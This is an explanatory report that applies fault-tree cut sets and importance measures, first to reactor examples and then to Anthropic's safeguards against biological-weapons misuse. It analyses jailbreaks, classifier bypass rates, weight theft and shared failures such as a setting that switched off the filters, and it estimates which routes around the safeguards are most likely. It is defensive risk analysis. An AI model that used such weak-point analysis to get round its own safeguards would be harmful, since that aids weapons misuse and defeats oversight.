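# Minimal cut sets and importance measures for prioritizing AI safeguards

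## Fault trees, cut sets and the measures that rank events

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method of estimating how likely a harm is by breaking it into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining the results. Engineers developed it for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, where disasters are too rare to count but the failures that lead to them, such as a stuck valve or a pump that will not start, happen often enough to measure. Its central tool is the fault tree, a diagram that uses AND and OR gates to show how failures combine to produce the harm. An analyst can use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm, and then calculate importance measures, which rank each failure by its effect on the total risk. These rankings help an operator with limited time and money decide what to inspect and improve.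 Developers of AI systems face a similar choice because they rely on several safeguards (measures that can stop a path to harm) at once, the safeguards fail at different rates, and developers cannot give them all the same attention.

The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). *Sensitivity Analysis of the Reactor Safety Study* (Parkinson, Rasmussen and Hinkle, 1979) tested how far the study's results moved when its inputs were changed. A review group advised the NRC to use fault trees more widely, and the agency, which had taught a short course on them since 1975, turned the course material into a textbook, the *Fault Tree Handbook*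 (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and NASA avoided it until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, because an early calculation had given an unacceptably low chance of mission success.

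### From a tree to its minimal cut sets

A fault tree connects a harm, called the top event, through gates to basic events, which are the failures or conditions that the analyst does not break down further. An OR gate lets a failure through when at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only when all of them occur. For example, if a malicious request has to get past two filters, the failures of the filters sit under an AND gate, while two separate routes to the same harm sit under an OR gate. Basic events can also be people's actions. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) includes an attacker's steps and a defender's steps alongside component failures, which is closer to what an AI developer needs, since much of the risk in AI comes from people who are trying to do harm.

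A fault tree need not be a tree in the mathematical sense. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) formally defines it as a graph without loops in which one basic event may feed several gates. This sharing causes most of the difficulty in fault tree calculations, and cut sets are the standard way to handle it.

The *Fault Tree Handbook* has a small example that shows how. A reactor draws cooling water through two pumps, either of which is enough, and then through a single valve. The top event T is "no flow of water to reactor". Three basic events can contribute:

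- A: pump 1 fails to run.
- B: pump 2 fails to run.
- C: the valve fails closed.

In the equations below, "+" means OR and "·" means AND. The example tree is more complicated than it needs to be, with the same events under several gates. Its equations are T = E1 · E2, where E1 = A + E3, E3 = B + C, E2 = C + E4 and E4 = A · B. The analyst starts with the equation for T and works down the tree, replacing each intermediate event with its expression.

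1. Put in the inputs of E1 and E2: T = (A + E3) · (C + E4).
2. Multiply out: T = A·C + E3·C + A·E4 + E3·E4.
3. Replace E3 by B + C: T = A·C + B·C + C·C + A·E4 + B·E4 + C·E4.
4. Write C for C·C, because "the valve fails and the valve fails" means only that the valve fails.
5. Drop A·C, B·C and C·E4. Each of them needs the valve failure plus something else, and the valve failure is enough by itself. This step is called absorption, and it leaves T = C + A·E4 + B·E4.
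6. Replace E4 by A·B. Both remaining products shrink to A·B, so T = C + A·B.

The minimal cut sets are therefore {C} and {A, B}, meaning that water stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail. These can be found from a sketch of the pipes, but the procedure is useful for systems with hundreds of components, where a sketch is not enough. Logically equivalent trees have the same minimal cut sets, so the result does not depend on which of them the analyst draws.

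Calculating gate by gate without this clean-up gives a badly wrong answer. Suppose that A has probability 0.1, B 0.2 and C 0.01 (invented numbers, far too high for a real reactor) and that the three failures are independent. The gate E1 then has probability 0.2872 and the gate E2 0.0298. An analyst who multiplied the two, as if they were independent inputs to an AND gate, would get 0.0086. The right answer is 0.0298, more than three times as much, because anything that triggers E2 also triggers E1.

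The cut sets can be converted into the combinations that keep the system safe, which the handbook calls minimal path sets. Here they are "valve open and pump 1 running" and "valve open and pump 2 running". This list is often more natural for someone in charge of safeguards because it shows what has to hold. In this example, the valve appears in both sets.

Cut sets can be roughly ranked before anyone assigns probabilities by their order, the number of basic events in each. A cut set of order one is a single point of failure, so a design rule that no single failure may defeat the system prohibits such cut sets. If every component fails about one time in a thousand, a single point of failure has a probability of about one in a thousand, a pair one in a million and a triple one in a billion, so order largely determines the ranking by probability. Ranking by order works poorly when failure probabilities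 are high and uneven. In the pump example, the pair {A, B} has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, twice that of the single event {C}.

Order also misleads when failures share a cause. One of the handbook's larger examples, a circuit with three motors, has a cut set of four events, the failures of a relay and three timers. If the timers are identical, one manufacturing fault or wrong setting could defeat all three, so the cut set is in effect a pair. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At the extreme, if pump 2 failed whenever pump 1 did, the pair {A, B} would have probability 0.1 instead of 0.02. Two AI filters trained on the same examples could similarly miss the same inputs, and the tree would not show this unless the analyst added it.

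### Three ways to calculate the top event

An analyst can calculate the probability of the top event from the minimal cut sets in three ways. The quickest is the rare-event approximation, which adds up the probabilities of the cut sets as if no two ever occurred together. For the pumps and valve, this gives 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03.

The min-cut upper bound is one minus the product of the cut sets' probabilities of not occurring. Here it is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298.

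The exact probability of the top event is the probability that at least one cut set occurs. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 machine-learning paper that borrows the idea from reliability theory, uses the same equality. This probability can be calculated by Shannon expansion, which splits the possibilities into cases that cannot overlap. In the first case, the valve fails, with probability 0.01. In the second, the valve works, with probability 0.99, and the top event occurs only if both pumps fail, with probability 0.02. The total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298.

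The upper bound equals the exact answer in this example because the basic events are independent and the two cut sets share no events. The plain sum is too high by 0.0002, the probability that both cut sets occur at once. When all the probabilities are small, the three answers are so close that it hardly matters which one is used.

The upper bound diverges from the exact probability when likely events appear in several cut sets. For two cut sets {X, Y} and {X, Z} in which every event has probability 0.5, the exact answer is 0.375, the upper bound is 0.4375 and the plain sum is 0.5. Weglian (2026), in *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, calls the double counting very small for failure probabilities below 0.001 and potentially significant when events above 0.1 appear in many cut sets. Large trees also have an error in the opposite direction, because programs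 cannot list every cut set and discard those below a truncation threshold. As an analyst lowers the threshold, the answer will at some point go from too low to too high, and Weglian notes that there is no way to tell when.

### Four measures of importance

An importance measure compares the top event's current probability, PB (for baseline), with what it would be if one basic event's probability changed. P0 is the top event's probability when the basic event's probability is set to zero, and P1 is the top event's probability when it is set to one. The four common measures are all calculated from these three numbers.

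- Birnbaum importance is P1 − P0, the difference between the event being certain and being impossible. The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed it in 1969.
- Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is (PB − P0) / PB, the share of today's risk that would go away if the event could not happen. J. B. Fussell and William Vesely developed it in the 1970s.
- Risk reduction worth (RRW) is PB / P0, the factor by which risk would fall if the event could not happen.
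- Risk achievement worth (RAW) is P1 / PB, the factor by which risk would rise if the event were certain.

Risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth come from *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the NRC on how much a reactor's containment and other safety functions mattered. Risk reduction worth was meant for choosing the improvements that would lower risk most, and risk achievement worth for choosing the features that most needed reliability assurance and maintenance. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) presented the pair in a journal as a way to help direct inspections and upgrades, and extended it to human actions as well as hardware. By 1993 the NRC's own PRA software included all four measures, according to the contents list of the *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual*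 (Russell, Atwood and colleagues, 1993), which calls the two worths "risk reduction" and "risk increase".

Names and formulas vary enough to confuse a reader comparing two studies. Some authors define RRW as the inverse ratio, P0 / PB. Weglian's slides give the formula for Birnbaum importance as the ratio P1 / P0, but the accompanying text describes it as the slope of a line, which is the difference P1 − P0.

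FV has two versions. Originally, it meant the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing the event, which for the valve is 0.01 / 0.0298, or 0.336. The formula with P0 gives 0.329 because it leaves out the cases in which the pumps would have failed anyway. Strictly, textbooks call the measure given by this formula criticality, and a trade article on Reliabilityweb distinguishes it from FV. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, make the same distinction between "fractional contribution" and FV. The difference is negligible for rare events, and the figures below use the formula with P0.

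RRW equals 1 / (1 − FV), so the two measures always rank events in the same order.

RAW and FV are also related, through the event's own probability p. If the basic events are independent, the top event's probability rises in a straight line as p goes from zero to one. Going from "impossible" to today's value covers a fraction p of the line, so PB − P0 = p (P1 − P0). Going from today's value to "certain" covers the rest, so P1 − PB = (1 − p)(P1 − P0). Divide the second equation by the first, and then rearrange:

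RAW = 1 + FV (1/p − 1)

With the cut-set version of FV, the formula is only a rare-event approximation. For the valve it gives 34.2, while the true value is 33.6. The formula shows why FV and RAW can differ so sharply. An event that accounts for a thousandth of today's risk and has a probability of one in 100,000 has an FV of only 0.001 but a RAW of about 101.

### Why the rankings disagree

Here are the four measures for the pumps and the valve, with PB = 0.0298.

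| Event | p | P0 | P1 | FV | RRW | Birnbaum | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pump 1 fails) | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.208 | 0.664 | 2.98 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
| B (pump 2 fails) | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.664 | 2.98 | 0.099 | 3.7 |
| C (valve fails closed) | 0.01 | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.329 | 1.49 | 0.980 | 33.6 |

FV and RRW rank the pumps first, while Birnbaum importance and RAW rank the valve first by a wide margin. All of these values are correct, and the rankings differ because the measures define importance differently.

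FV shows how much each component contributes to the current risk. Two thirds of that risk comes from both pumps failing together, so making either pump perfect would cut the risk from 0.0298 to 0.01, whereas making the valve perfect would cut it only to 0.02. RAW shows how much the risk would rise if a component failed. If pump 1 fails, pump 2 still works four times out of five, but if the valve sticks, the water stops. The valve contributes less to the current risk than the pumps only because it is reliable, so someone has to maintain that reliability.

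The same structure fits an AI service. Let A and B be the failures of two filters that someone must get past to misuse the model, and let C be the theft of the model, which bypasses both. A team that wanted to lower the risk this year would work on the filters, but the budget it must never cut would be the one for protection against theft.

Birnbaum importance also separates the two pumps, which FV cannot do because they always appear in the same cut set. Pump 1 scores 0.198 and pump 2 scores 0.099. Pump 1 scores higher, even though it is more reliable, because its backup is less reliable. An event's Birnbaum importance depends on everything in the tree except the event's own probability.

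The choice between FV and Birnbaum importance depends on what kind of improvement is available. Suppose the same money could halve the failure probability of any one component. Halving pump 1's would reduce the total risk by 0.0099 and halving the valve's would reduce it by 0.0049, so the pump is the better choice, in line with the FV ranking. If the money would instead reduce either component's failure probability by 0.005, the total risk would fall by 0.0049 for the valve but only 0.001 for the pump, so the valve is the better choice, in line with the Birnbaum ranking. It is not obvious which assumption suits AI safeguards, because nobody has much experience of what it costs to improve a filter from 90% to 95%.

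Sometimes one event dominates the risk and ranks first on every measure. Weglian's tutorial has a tree with five cut sets, one of which consists of a single event, also called A. The top event's baseline probability is 0.0101. It rises to 1.0 if A is certain and drops to about 0.0001 if A is impossible, so A has a RAW of 99, an RRW of 98 and an FV of 0.99. Another event, C, appears in three of the five cut sets, but making it certain raises that probability only to 0.0104, so the number of cut sets containing an event is a poor guide to its importance.

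Rankings also change once people act on them. Laitonen and Niemelä, two analysts at the Finnish nuclear regulator, point out in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* that a component with a high ranking gets more maintenance and becomes more reliable, which changes its importance. In the pump example, if extra care brings pump 1's failure probability down from 0.1 to 0.01, its FV falls from 0.66 to 0.17, so the pump looks much less important. Its RAW rises from 7 to 17, because the total risk is now lower and losing the pump would cause a larger relative increase. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 0.198. Someone who reran the analysis, looked only at FV and cancelled the extra maintenance would undo the gain. US reactor practice therefore uses FV and RAW together, with a numerical cut-off for each.

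Better maintenance therefore does not lower a high RAW. Weglian advises giving the function a backup. Adding a backup valve with the same failure probability of 0.01 and no shared cause of failure would replace the cut set {C} with one containing both valves, and the first valve's RAW would drop from 33.6 to about 1.5.

### Cut sets in writing on AI risk

Writers on AI risk have taken up fault trees and minimal cut sets, the first half of this method. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend fault trees for advanced AI and argue that minimal cut sets should be used to decide which scenarios to quantify and mitigate first. Jackson and colleagues mention minimal cut sets in a footnote, as a way to identify critical failure pathways. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists the international standard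 for fault tree analysis in its references.

The one fault tree that Touzet and colleagues sketch can be read in two ways because it has no brackets, and the two readings rank its events differently. The top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilizes an election. The branches are that AI generates convincing fake media, AND human oversight fails to detect it, OR micro-targeting delivers it to persuadable voters, OR a platform's recommendation algorithm amplifies it. If the AND joins only the first two events, the cut sets are {fakes, oversight}, {micro-targeting} and {amplification}, so micro-targeting alone could destabilize the election, even with no fake media to deliver. If the AND joins the fakes to any one of the other three, every cut set contains the fakes, which makes them a bottleneck, a step that every path to the harm must pass. If all four events have a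 probability of 0.1, the FV of the fakes is 0.04 on the first reading and 1 on the second. Touzet and colleagues surely meant the second.

Cut sets are much easier to find in this literature than FV, RAW and the other importance measures, which few researchers seem to calculate. The satellite-mission study reads each defence's influence from a list of minimal cut sets. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) adopts only those reactor strategies that need no probabilities. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) aims to quantify the risk that remains along AI agents' failure paths, and may come closest to an exception. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, find that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and therefore hard to use for deciding which mitigations come first. Reactor analysts use importance measures to make such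 decisions.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern AI systems do not break down into parts with known failure rates, and that they can fail in ways that no one put in the diagram. It compares the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. The older *Fault Tree Handbook* raises a similar concern, saying that a system with a calculated failure probability such as 10⁻¹⁶ will fail far more often than that, in some way the analysis left out. This seems the strongest objection to using importance measures on AI, because they cannot rank an event that is missing from the tree.

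The lack of good numbers is a lesser obstacle. Wisakanto and colleagues propose likelihood bands, each perhaps an order of magnitude wide, in place of single probabilities, and some rankings stay the same across a band that wide. Suppose we know only that the probability of event C in the pump example lies between 0.003 and 0.03. The FV ranking is then undecided, because C overtakes A and B if its probability exceeds 0.02. Birnbaum importance and RAW rank C first across the whole band.

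## Anthropic's layered protections against biological misuse

Anthropic uses several safeguards at once to stop people from using its Claude models to make biological weapons, and it has published enough about them for an analyst to draw a fault tree. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) presents the company's case that its safeguards are sufficient, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how they work.

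The models have become more capable since then. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It does not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, which would be CB-2. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, in that model's *System Card* (2026).

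These assessments rest on judgement rather than calculation. Anthropic says nobody can yet quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics, and it interprets its standard qualitatively, as a duty to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the company's latest decision on CB-2 but calls such assessments "a function of vibes". Cut sets suit this situation because an analyst can list them without knowing any probabilities.

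### What each safeguard does

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It belongs to the older ASL-2 baseline, and Anthropic does not expect it to stop a determined person. It is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a subject, and when Anthropic wrote its report, people could easily find them for most AI models.

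Real-time classifiers are separate language models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous answers. To train them, Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and permissible uses, generated example conversations for each, and fine-tuned the classifiers on them. In tests before release, the classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attack attempts built from 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of attacks that outside testers had used with some success against an early version, up from 93.1% for the previous system. On two public tests of hazardous biology knowledge, they blocked only 72.3% and 64.6%, but Anthropic did not aim for 100% because the tests leave out the questions closest to its threat model.

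These percentages are shares of a fixed list of attacks. A misuser can keep trying, so none of them is the kind of failure probability a fault tree needs. A public challenge on an earlier version, with eight questions about chemical weapons, comes closer to providing one. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four completed all eight, and those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average. Anthropic also ran bounties for outside testers between April and September 2026, against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers.

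Strict classifiers also block legitimate scientists. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further drop of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. When Fable blocks a biology request, the older Opus 5 answers instead.

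Account enforcement means detecting misuse after it occurs and stopping it. Slower, stronger classifiers review traffic offline, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. Enforcement cannot take back answers already given, but it can stop help that would extend over weeks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the people Anthropic blocked included scientists.

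Some legitimate biologists need answers that the classifiers block, so Anthropic offers vetted access. It checks that an organisation is genuine, has basic security and has complied with Anthropic's usage policy, then exempts it from some classifier actions. Anthropic keeps monitoring these users and can switch the classifiers back on. The exemption is now a separate product, Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic invites biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos through a recently expanded verification programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

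Weight security is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Someone with a copy could run the model on their own machines, where Anthropic couldn't monitor its use. For ASL-3, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including a rule that a second person must approve any access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the secure systems. The standard covers criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target the company specifically. By the end of 2026, Anthropic had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

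### The tree and its cut sets

The top event in this fault tree is a misuser getting sustained dangerous help from an AI model. The event requires sustained help because, in Anthropic's threat model, an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The tree excludes steps that every biological attack needs but that happen outside the company, such as laboratory work.

The probabilities below are invented. Each is the chance that a safeguard fails against one determined misuser.

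- R: refusal training fails, 0.3.
- C: the classifiers fail, 0.05.
- E: account enforcement fails, 0.2.
- V: vetting approves the misuser, 0.02.
- T: someone steals the weights and the misuser gets them, 0.002.
- O: another developer has released an equally capable open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download.

The top event is then R·C·E + V·R + T + O, and these four products are the minimal cut sets.

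| Route | What has to fail | Order | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | refusal, classifiers, enforcement | 3 | 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.003 |
| Wrongly vetted account | vetting, refusal | 2 | 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 |
| Stolen weights | weight security | 1 | 0.002 |
| Open-weight model | nothing at Anthropic | 1 | not set |

The first three rows match the routes that worry Anthropic. Its deployment report lists seven threat variants. Three involve jailbreaks, which the misuser may find publicly, discover alone or get from someone else, and all three fall under ordinary accounts. One involves abusing a trusted user's exemption, and two involve stolen weights. In the remaining variant, the misuser gets significant help without any of these because the classifiers do not recognise the help as dangerous, which the tree counts as a classifier failure. No variant involves another developer's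 model.

Weight theft is a minimal cut set on its own because every other safeguard except refusal training runs on Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic doubts that a model could pass the red-team tests in the company's standard once its weights were public, so the fault tree gives refusal training no credit when weights are stolen.

Leaving aside the open-weight model for now, the three routes add up to 0.011, which is close enough to the exact figure of 0.0109. Perfect classifiers would lower the total by 0.003, to 0.008, because the classifiers appear in only one of the three cut sets. The four importance measures, calculated exactly, are as follows.

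| Event | FV | RRW | Birnbaum | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fails | 0.82 | 5.5 | 0.030 | 2.9 |
| Vetting fails | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.296 | 27.6 |
| Classifiers fail | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.059 | 6.1 |
| Enforcement fails | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.015 | 2.1 |
| Theft succeeds | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.991 | 91.6 |

Refusal training has the highest FV although it is the leakiest safeguard, because both routes through an account include it. Theft has the lowest FV and by far the highest RAW, like the valve in the pump example.

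The ranking of vetting depends on whether the analyst counts the monitoring of vetted users, which the tree above leaves out. If enforcement worked as well on them as on everyone else, the vetted-user cut set would gain a third event, and its contribution would fall from 0.006 to 0.0012. The total would be 0.0062, ordinary accounts would be the largest route, and perfect classifiers would remove nearly half of the risk instead of about a quarter. Enforcement probably works less well on vetted users, since a biologist's legitimate work can look like the misuse that monitoring is meant to detect. If it failed half the time on them, the two account routes would contribute 0.003 each. Anthropic publishes no figure that would settle how well enforcement works on vetted users.

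The availability of a comparable open-weight model may change over time. Mathur reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. The estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models, but Chinese developers have released many of the strongest open-weight models. If the same gap held for biology, an open model would have matched Opus 4 at some time between November 2025 and May 2026. For Anthropic's newest model, the event O would be false at release and become true within about a year. Anthropic's safeguards would then delay misuse, and they would matter less the longer a model stayed in service.

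Anthropic has some influence over this event. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that other developers train models on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale, which can copy Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. According to the same report, Anthropic says its protections cut the data collected this way by 90% to 99%.

If O had a probability of 0.05, the total would be 0.060 and the FV of the classifiers would drop from 0.27 to 0.05. The absolute reduction from perfect classifiers would hardly change, at 0.0028 instead of 0.0029, and Anthropic's own safeguards would rank the same on every measure. The probability of O therefore affects how much the safeguards matter overall, but Anthropic can rank them without knowing it. An analyst could also exclude O by limiting the top event to help from Anthropic's models. However, Anthropic measures harm against a baseline in which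 attackers have only the tools of 2023, so help from an open model released since then also counts.

### What order can settle without probabilities

Even without probabilities, the list of cut sets shows two single points of failure, theft and the open-weight model, which no improvement to refusal training, classifiers, enforcement or vetting can affect. It also shows the limits of each safeguard. For example, better classifiers can reduce only the probability of the ordinary-account set.

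A path set is a combination of safeguards that keeps the system safe. If we ignore the open-weight model, the system has three path sets, which combine secure weights with refusal, with vetting and classifiers, or with vetting and enforcement. Because all three include secure weights, no other safeguard can make up for the loss of weight security.

Anthropic could rank the two account routes without agreeing on how reliable refusal training is, because both routes include it and its failure probability cancels out. The route through a wrongly vetted account is the more likely of the two if vetting fails more often than classifiers and enforcement fail together, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 in the example.

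As with the pumps and the valve, however, a route's order is a poor guide to its probability. Stolen weights have the lowest order and ordinary accounts the highest, but with these numbers stolen weights are the least likely of the three routes. If Anthropic improved its vetting so that it failed only 0.5% of the time, the probability of the two-event set would fall to 0.0015 and the three-event set would become the most likely.

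The order of a cut set also depends on how far the analyst breaks events down. Theft is a single event in this tree, but a thief would have to reach the weights and then get them out before anyone noticed. With invented probabilities of 0.04 and 0.05 for these steps, the route would still have a probability of 0.002, but its order would be two. A single point of failure may therefore be a real weakness or just an event that the analyst has not broken down. The more than 100 controls suggest that theft is closer to the second case, at least for the attackers whom the standard covers.

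Theft is still a reason for concern because Anthropic can suspend an account but cannot recall a stolen copy of the model, which the thief could pass on to many other people. The tree counts misuse through an account and misuse of a stolen copy each as one occurrence of the top event. The results would also change if misusers switched to whichever route is easiest, because the probabilities would then depend on one another.

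### A cause that defeats two safeguards

The product 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a shared cause, S, can also defeat refusal training and the classifiers together, with an invented probability of 0.01. This adds a cut set, {S, E}, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. S also defeats refusal training on the vetted route, which adds a second cut set, {S, V}, with a probability of 0.0002. The total rises from 0.011 to 0.0132.

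The probability of the ordinary route rises by two thirds, from 0.003 to 0.005, and its smallest cut set now has two events instead of three. Someone testing the classifiers alone would barely notice, since their overall failure probability would rise only from 0.05 to 0.0595. To find the shared cause, testers would have to check how often the classifiers fail on requests that get past the model's refusals.

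Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets past both the model's refusals and the classifiers. In a published estimate, it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Read as a probability, that is at most 0.1 to 0.2, or up to 10 to 20 times the invented value of S. Setting S to 0.1 would put {S, E} at 0.02, almost twice the original total for all three routes.

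That would overstate the risk, because a jailbreak that works for a day does not provide weeks of help, and Anthropic says most jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. The size of the shared cause therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company responds. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. In one test, retraining a classifier on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

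The clearest real example of a shared cause was a misapplied setting, not a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. The setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never saw the traffic. About 50,000 people had access, vetted by outside vendors whose screening was often weak.

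One setting had thus removed two safeguards, classifiers and enforcement, leaving refusal training and the vendors' screening. The same two safeguards remained in the case of the wrongly vetted account, but here the vetting was much weaker. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got access this way before April 2026. If the chance of that was 0.5 (again an invented figure), this route alone had a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, more than 13 times the total of 0.011.

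Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse after a model scanned every message users had sent and staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that had not come from its own teams or deliberate safety tests. But the company had not considered the contractor platforms in its February 2026 risk report, and it has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. The calculation above would also have missed this branch, because an analyst working from the company's published threat variants would not have drawn it. Anthropic says the discovery makes it think other such gaps are more likely.

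### How independent the safeguards are

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that shared failures are a general concern, using the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai also checked seven techniques for training AI systems to behave safely against seven conditions that could defeat them. They found that three techniques that are easy to add to current models, including the feedback from human raters that most developers use, share nearly all of their weaknesses.

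Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It concerns techniques for preventing AI systems from causing harm on their own, so it is not direct evidence about protections against misuse, but the reasoning also applies to Anthropic's safeguards. The classifiers are language models, like the model they guard, and the same company decided what both should treat as dangerous. Anthropic says its protection is weaker against weapons other than those it has focused on. A mistake about which weapons matter would weaken both the classifiers and the offline monitoring, and more computing power for the monitoring would not fix it.

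Safeguards do not have to be fully independent to be worth having. Dung and Mai themselves favour several layers because they consider no single technique reliable enough. A small change to their example shows how much partial independence helps. Suppose that a shared cause with a probability of 0.01 defeats every layer, and that each layer's other failures are independent, so that each still fails one time in ten overall. The probability that every layer fails is then about 0.018 with two layers, 0.011 with three and 0.010 with ten. The second layer cuts the risk by more than a factor of five, but layers beyond the third add almost nothing, because the risk cannot fall below 0.01 while the shared cause remains.

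Both sides have a point, and they disagree about the size of the shared cause. Nobody seems to have measured it for Anthropic's safeguards, though some look more independent than others. Vetting depends on people checking organisations, weight security depends partly on physical keys and second approvals, and the outside firms that look for leaked credentials do not rely on a classifier's judgement of biology. The contractor gap shows that safeguards with different purposes can still depend on the same setting.

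Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques, even over techniques that fail less often. The example tree supports this. Without the shared cause, halving the failure probability of either the classifiers or enforcement reduces the total by 0.0015. With the shared cause, halving the classifiers' own failure probability still reduces it by 0.0015, but halving that of enforcement reduces it by 0.0025, because enforcement is the only safeguard left on an ordinary account when the other two fail together.

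## Bottlenecks shared by every route to a biological attack

The fault tree for Anthropic's safeguards stopped where a misuser gets sustained help from a model, but a biological attack needs much more than that. At the level of detail that public policy reports use, an attack has five stages: intent, planning, acquisition of materials, laboratory work and release. Someone advised by Claude, someone advised by an open-weight model and a trained biologist with no AI would each have to get through all five, so each stage is a bottleneck. FV cannot rank bottlenecks against each other, and the other measures need some care to interpret.

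### A step that factors out

Suppose that a step S appears in all three cut sets of a small tree. The analyst can then take it outside the bracket:

T = S·X + S·Y + S·Z = S·(X + Y + Z)

If S and the bracket are independent and have probabilities s and r, the risk is s × r. The importance measures for S follow from this product.

- With S impossible, the risk is zero, so FV is (sr − 0) / sr = 1 and RRW is infinite. This holds for any value of s.
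- With S certain, the risk is r, so RAW is r / sr = 1/s.
- Birnbaum importance is r − 0 = r, the probability of everything else.

Halving s halves the risk, whatever the other steps look like.

A pure chain is a tree with a single cut set, so every step is a bottleneck. The table below treats the five stages as a chain for one hypothetical person. The probabilities are invented, and each is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones. Their product is 0.0002.

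| Stage | Probability | FV | RAW | Birnbaum | Risk if halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Planning | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Acquisition | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Laboratory work | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| Release | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

All five stages have the same FV. RAW and Birnbaum importance both rank laboratory work first because it is the stage least likely to succeed. If a new technology made laboratory work easy for everyone, the risk would rise twentyfold, whereas making planning easy would only double it. Keeping the least likely stage difficult therefore matters most.

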